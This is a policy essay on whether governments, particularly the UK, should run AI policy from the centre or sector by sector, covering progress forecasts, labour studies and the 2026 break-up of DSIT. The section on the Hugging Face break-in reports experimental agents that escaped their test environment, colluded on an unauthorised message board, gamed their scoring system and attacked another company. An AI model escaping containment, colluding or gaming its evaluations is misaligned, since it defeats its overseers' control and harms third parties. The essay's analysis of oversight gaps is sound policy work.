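The first premise is a forecast, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

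Forecasters underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those in September 2026.

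Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The record therefore supports the premise about research ability much better than the premise about a century of progress, which it is too early to confirm or refute.

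Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of the evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the previous year's rate, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which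 makes them less productive at work.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving AI on a fixed stock of computing power for long enough to compress years of progress into months. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

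Erdil's doubts push back the argument's dates more than they refute it, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario doesn't depend on the feedback loop. The dates affect what a government should build. If the scenario Christiano gives a one-in-three chance came true, no new statute would be ready, and ministers would have to rely on the staff and powers they already had. A date of 2040 would leave nearly three full British parliaments in which to pass laws, train inspectors and correct early mistakes. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that either forecast calls for a sensible plan.

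### If the alarm is false

People who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology*, can object that a false alarm would waste attention that governments need elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, and that, like home insurance, it has to be arranged before the danger is evident.

That is fair for training officials, clearing them to use the best models, or paying a few experts to study space law. It is less convincing for a permanent place on the cabinet's agenda, which displaces something else. If AI displaces flood defence for two years, and this costs 3 billion a year, the loss is 6 billion. At Erdil's probability of 20 per cent, the cabinet's attention must improve the outcome of an explosion by more than 30 billion to justify that loss. At 50 per cent, the figure is 12 billion.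 Both sums are tiny compared with the effects of an industrial revolution, so the disagreement over probabilities hardly affects the answer.

But this calculation is easy to misuse, because the 30 billion has to be the difference that the cabinet's attention makes, not the amount at stake. If ministers discuss superintelligence every month and decide nothing, the difference is zero however large the explosion. False alarms also make the next warning harder to believe. Governments could limit this harm by agreeing in advance on a trigger for moving from cheap to expensive preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's 26 per cent measures something slightly different, at one company, but a government could ask every large developer for a comparable number.

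### Emergencies and concentrated power

Calling AI an emergency helps get a leader's attention, but it also makes giving that leader power easier. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, wrote in a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, that the threat AI scientists describe is greater than the one the world saw in 1945. Voters who believe this may accept secrecy and central command they would otherwise refuse.

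MacAskill and Moorhouse make much of the case against this themselves. They point out that even a dictator currently depends on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, whereas a ruler with AI systems loyal to that ruler alone would not need them. They list seizures of power by people already in office among their grand challenges, and warn that merging the development of advanced AI into one project could increase this danger while reducing the pressure to cut corners on safety. Some people in the industry have similar worries. *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball's launch post for the blog of an OpenAI team on preserving individual rights, opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back power.

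Supporters of a central role can answer that an office can monitor AI without having the power to command. An auditor that reports to parliament informs the public without giving the prime minister more power, and a legislature can attach an expiry date to any emergency power. Such limits are easiest to pass early, before anyone knows who would gain from breaking them. This answer works for an office like the one Policy Exchange proposes, but not for one that chooses the models for the army, the police and the tax authority, because whoever captured that office would have most of what a coup requires.

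### From importance to ownership

A reader could accept everything MacAskill and Moorhouse say and still think the prime minister need not be involved. Their first four premises establish that governments should prepare. The fifth, that separate ministries would miss something, shows that somebody should look across them, but a finance ministry or a national audit office could do that. Only the sixth premise, that the centre would do the job better than the alternatives, supports central ownership in particular, and it has the least evidence.

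The best institution to take charge also differs from one grand challenge to the next. A single well-staffed supervisor of the leading developers might be the best guard against AI systems escaping control. Engineered pathogens concern health and security officials who already work on pandemics. If a leader uses AI to stay in power, the leader's own office is the worst institution to handle it, and the job belongs to courts and parliament. MacAskill and Moorhouse remark that most challenges of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines, and that questions such as missile defence are not really about AI either. This counts equally against handing everything to an AI ministry or to an AI office close to the prime minister.

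Rapid change seems to favour central decision-making, since a prime minister can settle in an afternoon what two ministries might argue over for a year, but it also overloads the centre. Suppose a cabinet can properly decide 20 large questions a year, and ten years' worth of change arrives in one. The cabinet can then decide only 20 of the 200 questions it would otherwise have had time for, and the other 180 go undecided unless somebody else has the authority to decide them. So the faster the change, the more a government has to delegate beforehand.

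*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, suggests a more modest way to use the argument, which is to identify the considerations that deserve extra weight because of superintelligence and the direction in which they should shift a policy, whatever its starting point. Under this approach, a country with strong, separate ministries would centralise somewhat, but countries would not all have to adopt the same design of government.

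The best candidates for central government are decisions in which one ministry's solution causes another ministry's problem. For example, giving AI systems legal rights might reduce their incentive to seize power but also forbid some of the methods developers use to control them. A justice ministry and a safety regulator could reach sensible but conflicting views on this, and neither has the authority to overrule the other.

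## The case for treating it as ordinary policy, sector by sector

Someone can expect AI to change society as much as the industrial revolution did and still want health officials to handle AI in hospitals and financial regulators to handle it in banks. The best-known support for this combination of views comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, much like electricity or the internet. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, and they do not think controlling it requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

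In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution". He was correcting readers, who often take "normal" to mean minor. His description is close to Karnofsky's definition, so the dispute with MacAskill and Moorhouse is mainly about how fast the change will come and whether people will stay in charge of it. The case for handling AI sector by sector combines Narayanan's view of speed and control with a separate argument about what regulators know.

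### Why an enormous change could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as a better way for software to recognise patterns in images. Innovation turns a method into a product, for example a program that marks possible tumours on scans. Adoption happens when a hospital decides to use the program. Narayanan's later talks add a stage of adaptation, in which organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of the product.

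Progress in AI research directly speeds up only the first stage, invention. Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 15 years, for a total of 25. If AI made invention instantaneous and halved product development time, the whole process would still take 21.5 years. The later stages depend on training, contracts, safety rules and agreement among people with conflicting interests. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

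This argument is weaker if AI can shorten the later stages too. A new company built around AI has no old workflow to change, and it could take customers from firms that are still retraining their staff. Regulation and physical construction would still slow adoption, but adaptation might take five years instead of fifteen.

The most important claim for classifying AI is that its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If that is right, governments have the most influence at the point of use, where sector regulators already work.

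### Users, working hours and jobs

OpenAI's rapid user growth is compatible with predictions of slow change. According to Tech.eu (2025), ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. People can start using a free chatbot without institutions such as hospitals having to reorganise, and a weekly user may ask for only one recipe.

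Working hours are a better measure of how far AI has changed the economy than the share of people who use it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. These figures predate the latest models. Adoption has also been much faster inside the AI industry, where Anthropic has rapidly handed over research work to its own models. Few hospitals could change that quickly. But faster work would have the largest consequences in AI research, which may also be the industry with the lowest barriers to adoption.

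Studies of employment published in 2026 give mixed results. *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. This comparison filters out anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a weak economy, but it can't by itself rule out a slump that hit the exposed occupations harder.

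*Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall for some time before the effect on headcount is noticeable. If a firm with 1,000 employees loses 100 a year and cuts its usual 100 hires by a fifth, it ends the year with 980 employees, a 2 per cent fall that is easy to miss in employment statistics.

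Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the Canadian decline probably has another cause.

So far, the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than it fits sudden mass unemployment. Labour and education ministries could respond to a shortage of first jobs with tools they already have. But the studies cover only about four years, and a transformation lasting decades might at first look much like a faster one.

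### Resilience and extraordinary powers

Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who can use a new model the day it comes out. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not of danger. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) argues that AI creates risks even its developers do not foresee, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products.

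In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They base their argument about misuse instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They call a government intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency orders. An intervention with any of these features needs stronger justification but is not ruled out.

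Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI capabilities out of circulation for long. Nuclear non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the need for enriched uranium makes bombs easier to control. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best. To stop this spread, a government would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control where researchers may work, then tighten these controls as capabilities improved.

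Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Automated tools that find software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have used them to repair their own systems, which they can often access more fully than attackers can. For biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions caused harm, and that teenagers once knocked leading shopping sites and search engines offline. They also expect hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk.

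Much of this work, such as patching a hospital's computers, belongs in individual sectors, but it also requires legislation, money, early-warning systems and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the American federal government is bad at these things, which is one reason executive orders are tempting. A country could follow their advice and still need a central office to get ministries to pay for shared defences. They use "ordinary policy" to mean policy made through normal democratic procedures, whether it is centralised or divided among sectors.

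A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that they object to early laws on superintelligence but not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. They also said they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse social harms as well as catastrophes. For example, they had not predicted that flattering chatbots would harm some people, and they thought AI's social effects were harder to foresee than its technical progress.

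Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, was surprised that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. In their most important clarification, they replied that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are mostly outside the software and can't be removed by better technical design. They also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

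By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, made AI's future effects unlike its past ones. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they had founded a research organisation to measure progress towards such a discontinuity. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for "dramatic institutional change". In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had produced on open-ended questions. Kapoor and colleagues say that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, and that the gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks is growing. AI's recent successes in mathematics fit the first claim, since a computer can check a proof, but how long the gap will last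 is much less certain.

These changes do not refute the theory of slow diffusion, but they make it conditional. Someone then has to check whether the condition still holds, and medicines and aviation regulators have neither the mandate nor the access to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", so a government that adopts their view has good reason to fund a small monitoring team.

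### A scan-reading tool from approval to complaint

The argument from expertise does not depend on any forecast. In a podcast by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Kapoor argued that governing AI well requires people who know the field in which it is used. Britain relied on similar reasoning when it gave existing regulators principles to apply instead of passing one AI law. A medical regulator, for example, would bring knowledge of medicine to assessing a tool that marks suspected lung cancers on chest scans.

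In most rich countries, the manufacturer would first need approval from the medical device regulator. Suppose the manufacturer submits a trial of 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. Radiologists working alone found 80 cancers and raised 500 false alarms. With the tool, they found 90 and raised 900 false alarms. A medical regulator would notice that doctors missed twenty cancers without the tool, while an official who examined only the AI might worry about the ten missed with it.

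The regulator must still decide whether finding ten more cancers is worth 400 more false alarms. It may be if a false alarm leads to a second scan, but perhaps not if it leads to a biopsy, which can collapse a lung. The answer also depends on how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the patient. These questions are not mainly about AI, and the regulator has weighed similar trade-offs for other tests. It can limit approval to certain patients and types of scanner.

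Next, a hospital decides whether to buy the tool. It compares the price with the cost of hiring another radiologist, makes sure it works on the hospital's own machines and decides who reads the scan first. A health inspectorate can check whether staff follow the procedure, particularly late at night, when a tired doctor may accept whatever the software suggests.

Suppose a patient complains that a hospital missed a tumour. If the hospital's records show that a doctor overrode a correct warning from the software, the body that licenses doctors could take up the case. If the hospital used a scanner outside the terms of its approval, the inspectorate would have to deal with it. If an update made the software worse, the device regulator could demand the manufacturer's test results and order a correction or a recall. The patient could also seek compensation in court. In each case, somebody already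 has the legal power to act and can weigh the error against the other risks of treatment.

This chain has a gap when the manufacturer builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model. A fault in that model might also affect a bank's lending decisions, and expertise in one sector is little help with a fault shared across several. The device regulator can hold the manufacturer responsible but may have no power over the model's developer, and the financial regulator may never hear about the complaint.

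### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later let two staff members from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

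OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to solve. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. They ran in separate test environments, so an inspector who checked the environments one at a time could easily have missed the danger. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

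Preventing this incident required somebody who knew about the test and could insist on a more secure environment, and no sector regulator fits that description. A medicines or financial regulator had no product to examine, because the agents were not working for a hospital or a bank. A data protection authority could investigate a leak of personal information, and a cybersecurity agency could have advised Hugging Face, but neither would normally inspect an AI company's experiments beforehand.

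California's frontier AI law did not fill the gap either, and KQED reported in a headline that the incident had slipped past it. A law specifically about AI therefore does not guarantee prevention, which depends on whether the law gives someone the power to inspect the testing and demand changes. A central AI office without that power would have been no more useful than the medicines regulator.

The incident is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent with a route to the internet is already deployed, whatever its developer calls the exercise. That is reasonable, but it means a company can deploy an AI system with no customers and without any regulator knowing. They also wrote in their 2025 guide that keeping AI under control without first perfecting its goals does not "even seem particularly hard", but one of the world's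 leading developers failed to do it.

California's lawsuit supports them on a different point. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for its experiments, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If a court accepts this, the break-in will look much like an industrial accident at a badly supervised plant, one that better containment and monitoring could have prevented. But governments usually send inspectors to dangerous plants, and nobody had that role here.

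### How far cybersecurity and liability law reach

Defenders of the sectoral approach can reply that the law already covers such acts, whether a person or a program carries them out. California sued under unfair competition and public nuisance statutes that legislators did not write for AI. It seeks penalties and a court order that could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. Like California, other states needed no AI ministry to act, and they did so within weeks of the attack. The Alabama Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), announced a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company.

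Hugging Face's own defences also support this reply, because they stopped the attack before any government knew about it. But a village school doesn't have the security staff that an AI company has.

Laws against hacking are an uncertain remedy because they often require intent. OpenAI told its models to hack, but not to attack another company. Civil liability can work without intent, and it encourages companies to take care because they expect to pay for any damage. Suppose that better containment costs a developer 10 million a year and reduces the annual chance of an accident costing 400 million by five percentage points. The containment would prevent an average of 20 million in damage a year, so a developer that always had to pay for the damage would buy it. If victims could trace only 40 per cent of accidents to the developer, containment would save it only 8 million a year, less than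 the 10 million it costs, and the developer would do better financially to take the risk.

Tracing is difficult. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that American state laws may be badly equipped for events like this one and that some incidents may go unreported. It cites two others that came to light later, including the breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. Liability also deters less when an accident could cost more than the company is worth, because bankruptcy limits what the owners can lose.

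There is also disagreement about who should pay for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience partly because it imposes no costs on AI companies. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hospitals need better defences either way, but a developer that bears none of the cost has less reason to contain its agents.

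A legal duty to test dangerous models securely, with inspections, would meet most of these objections. It would also be fairly ordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, because the harm has already happened once, the duty would fall on the company running the test, and a legislature could pass the law in the normal way. The inspectors would need to cover every leading developer, whatever sector its customers work in, but they could belong to an existing cybersecurity agency.

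## How the United Kingdom moved AI from a technology department to the prime minister's office

Britain has tried several of these arrangements in less than four years. In 2023 the government gave AI policy to a new technology department and left binding rules to existing regulators. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department and moved AI strategy into an office that serves the prime minister and the cabinet. In November he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Britain centralised its AI policy without passing an AI law that applies across sectors, and regulators continued to supervise AI in their own fields.

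### A department for science and technology

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. According to the UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), it combined research policy from the business department with digital policy from the culture department. The same reshuffle gave energy and climate policy a department of their own. AI appeared only once in DSIT's six priorities, at the end of a list of planned reforms.

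A month later, DSIT set out its policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Ministers chose not to put the principles into law at first. The medicines and financial regulators would use their existing powers, while a central team would look for risks that no regulator covered.

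Later ministers kept this policy. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie quotes one of them, Baroness Lloyd, saying that AI is regulated "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". Ritchie agrees that this works for some issues but wants separate rules for the most powerful models.

The government handled those models through a research body instead. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak in Downing Street that AI's abilities were accelerating. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test leading models, often before release. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports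 that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

The institute and AI policy both still belonged to DSIT, the technology department. But the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also gave technical advice on AI to Keir Starmer, who succeeded Sunak as prime minister in July 2024.

Starmer's government soon enlarged DSIT to make it the "digital centre of government". The department took over the Government Digital Service, which builds and sets standards for online public services, and a team called the Incubator for AI, as Markson (2024) reported in *Digital bodies move from Cabinet Office to DSIT*. In January 2025 ministers adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose fifty recommendations covered computing power, sites for data centres and wider use of AI in public services. In his Commons statement *Artificial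 Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the plan to economic growth and better health care and education.

However, DSIT treated AI as more than an industry. In a March 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the department, wrote that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". His answer suggests that a technology department could take transformative AI seriously, but it does not show whether the department could make others do so.

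### The break-up of July 2026

Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day in office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes the main moves, and Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* lists individual teams from an internal document that DSIT confirmed. AI and related work ended up in three places.

| New home | Main functions received |
|---|---|
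| Cabinet Office, including the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, the AI Security Institute, a new AI Taskforce |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Research funding, the Sovereign AI Fund, AI growth and infrastructure policy |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Government Digital Service, Incubator for AI, cyber security policy, digital infrastructure, online safety |

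Suppose the tax authority wants to use a British company's AI system to answer letters from taxpayers. The Cabinet Office leads on adoption and has the experts who can test the model. The culture department is responsible for digital standards and cyber security policy, and the business department may have public money invested in the company. Before July, one secretary of state could settle a disagreement among these teams, but now it may involve three.

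The government justified the change by saying that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of industry, culture and public services. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, added that the "transformative scale" of AI advances required a whole-of-government approach from the centre. Ministers therefore cited technology's breadth as a reason to disperse most of DSIT, and AI's scale as a reason to centralise part of it. Neither reason is enough by itself. For example, money also affects every field of government, but that is not treated as a reason to abolish the Treasury.

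The change may have had a less lofty motive. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the idea began in the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the newspaper that officials there had resented losing their digital teams in 2024. That explanation fits badly with the Government Digital Service's move to the culture department rather than back to the Cabinet Office.

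### The AI Taskforce and its vaccine model

Four days after taking office, Burnham appointed Lord Vallance, who had just left government as science minister, to chair the AI Taskforce. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy and spread AI through the public sector. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the reporting lines:

- The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, who is the most senior civil servant.
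- Vallance, as chair, reports directly to the prime minister.
- Narayan leads the Taskforce politically, attends cabinet, and also has a post in the business department.

In August the government appointed Ollie Ilott as director general to lead the Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Taskforce now has a chair, a minister and a senior official who all lead it in some sense. If Vallance wanted hospitals to adopt a system quickly and Narayan wanted more testing first, only the prime minister would clearly outrank both.

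The Cabinet Office cited the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that an empowered unit answering to the prime minister can achieve a lot. Kate Bingham, who chaired it, reported directly to the prime minister, but its staff worked in the business department. Its success is therefore better evidence for having a unit's head report to the prime minister than for moving the unit out of its ministry.

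The vaccine team also had a much narrower job. It had to obtain effective vaccines as soon as possible, it had billions of pounds to spend on them, and anyone could count the doses. The AI Taskforce is supposed to improve growth, prosperity and public services, and no single number would show whether it had succeeded.

The July announcement was mostly about these opportunities. Burnham wanted AI to power "a new industrial revolution", and Narayan went further, calling AI probably the most significant technology in human history. Fear of losing control of AI became prominent in Burnham's own arguments only later in the year.

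### Split responsibilities and the cost of moving

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government called the break-up a mistake. DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's digital strategy. Narayan now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also doubts that a central location will speed up adoption, because the digital service struggled to transform government when it was in the Cabinet Office.

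James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, remembers the digital service's early years more favourably. Cabinet Office backing allowed it to force reluctant departments to modernise their websites. The two accounts are compatible if central backing helped at first and then faded. Both suggest that the culture department, which has traditionally had little political weight, will find it hard to impose standards on other departments.

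Ball considers AI policy the most fragmented part of the new structure. The incubator went to the culture department, the business department took charge of AI preparedness and emerging technologies, and the security institute went to the centre of government. Ball could not tell how much of this Narayan would oversee day to day. By trying to embed AI everywhere, Burnham may have divided responsibility too widely for anyone to take charge of it.

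MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that seven weeks later, in September, the government had still not settled where a small number of DSIT's policy areas and corporate functions would go. On 30 November, the AI Security Institute's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

Reorganising departments costs money because they have to buy or connect IT systems and align the salaries of people who now do similar work side by side. They also lose working time, which doesn't appear in any budget. If 3,000 officials who each cost £80,000 a year lost a quarter of their time for six months, the lost work would be worth £30 million. Dunlop says a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in total, though this is a general figure and not an estimate for DSIT.

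DSIT had already been through some of this disruption repeatedly. A week before it was abolished, DSIT (2026) published a statement listing four changes to its responsibilities announced in 2025 alone. One moved cyber security to DSIT from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, and thirteen months later Burnham moved it to the culture department. In Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, a peer recounts a complaint by Laura Gilbert, a former director of the Incubator for AI, that the break-up came in the same week that staff affected by the previous reorganisation finally moved to new laptops.

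Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that a change like this takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. DSIT existed for about 41 months, so if it took 12 months to settle in, it spent nearly 30 per cent of that time doing so.

The loss of expertise is harder to measure. Critics feared that specialists would leave or lose touch with former colleagues. In October, however, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the security institute had more than a hundred technical experts. That suggests the most specialised team survived the move, but the figure is little evidence about the officials who used to connect the institute's findings with research funding or digital infrastructure.

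### The case for abolishing DSIT

Several people who knew DSIT well welcomed its closure. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026), the former science minister George Freeman complained that it had focused too much on AI and too little on other technologies. Greg Clark, another former minister, thought that reuniting science with business would break down silos. Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser, argued that scientists had become too comfortable making their case to people who already agreed with them. She also expected science to benefit from having both a powerful business secretary and an AI minister at the cabinet table.

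These are mainly arguments about science policy. Freeman's complaint is the most relevant to AI because it implies that a subject growing this fast can crowd out everything else in its department. Moving AI elsewhere may help satellites and semiconductors, whether or not it helps AI. The opposite risk, as Johnson warned, is that the AI work left in the business department will now compete with steel and workers' rights for ministers' time.

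DSIT also had weaknesses, including a succession of interim leaders and difficulty winning support from other departments. Dunlop responds that Burnham could have given it the backing it lacked. That would have been cheaper, but a prime minister's support for a department can fade, and DSIT would still have had no authority over departments of equal rank.

In *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*, Hillman (2026) thinks people matter more than structure. Because every structure has awkward boundaries, Hillman asks whether ministers are competent, get on with colleagues and sit on the right committees, and whether the prime minister and the Treasury listen to them. By these criteria, the new arrangement looks better than its organisation chart suggests. Narayan already knew the subject and had endorsed Policy Exchange's blueprint for a state prepared for superintelligence, and Vallance had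 been the government's chief scientific adviser.

Hillman's view has a limit because people leave, and structure matters most when a new minister lacks those relationships or has no interest in AI. Hillman also sympathises with critics of constant reorganisation. In 2010 the Institute for Government warned that such changes were "usually poorly managed" and "always costly", and recommended a vote in parliament before any large one. Burnham announced the break-up without holding such a vote.

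### The warning of 30 November

By the autumn AI had become a much bigger political issue. On 30 November the AI Security Institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), signed by its two directors. The directors were highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They judged that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

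The AI Security Institute explained the reasoning behind the letter the same day in *Technical primer*. AI agents already write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people set research priorities and judge the results. This could set off the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The institute said that progress could also slow down, so the letter was a warning about a possibility, not a dated forecast.

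Burnham cited the letter before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. It also said the Budget had provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

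Burnham also wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

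The security institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

A cyberattack had meanwhile forced services at the work and pensions department offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He asked the cabinet secretary to commission a review of every department's defences. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

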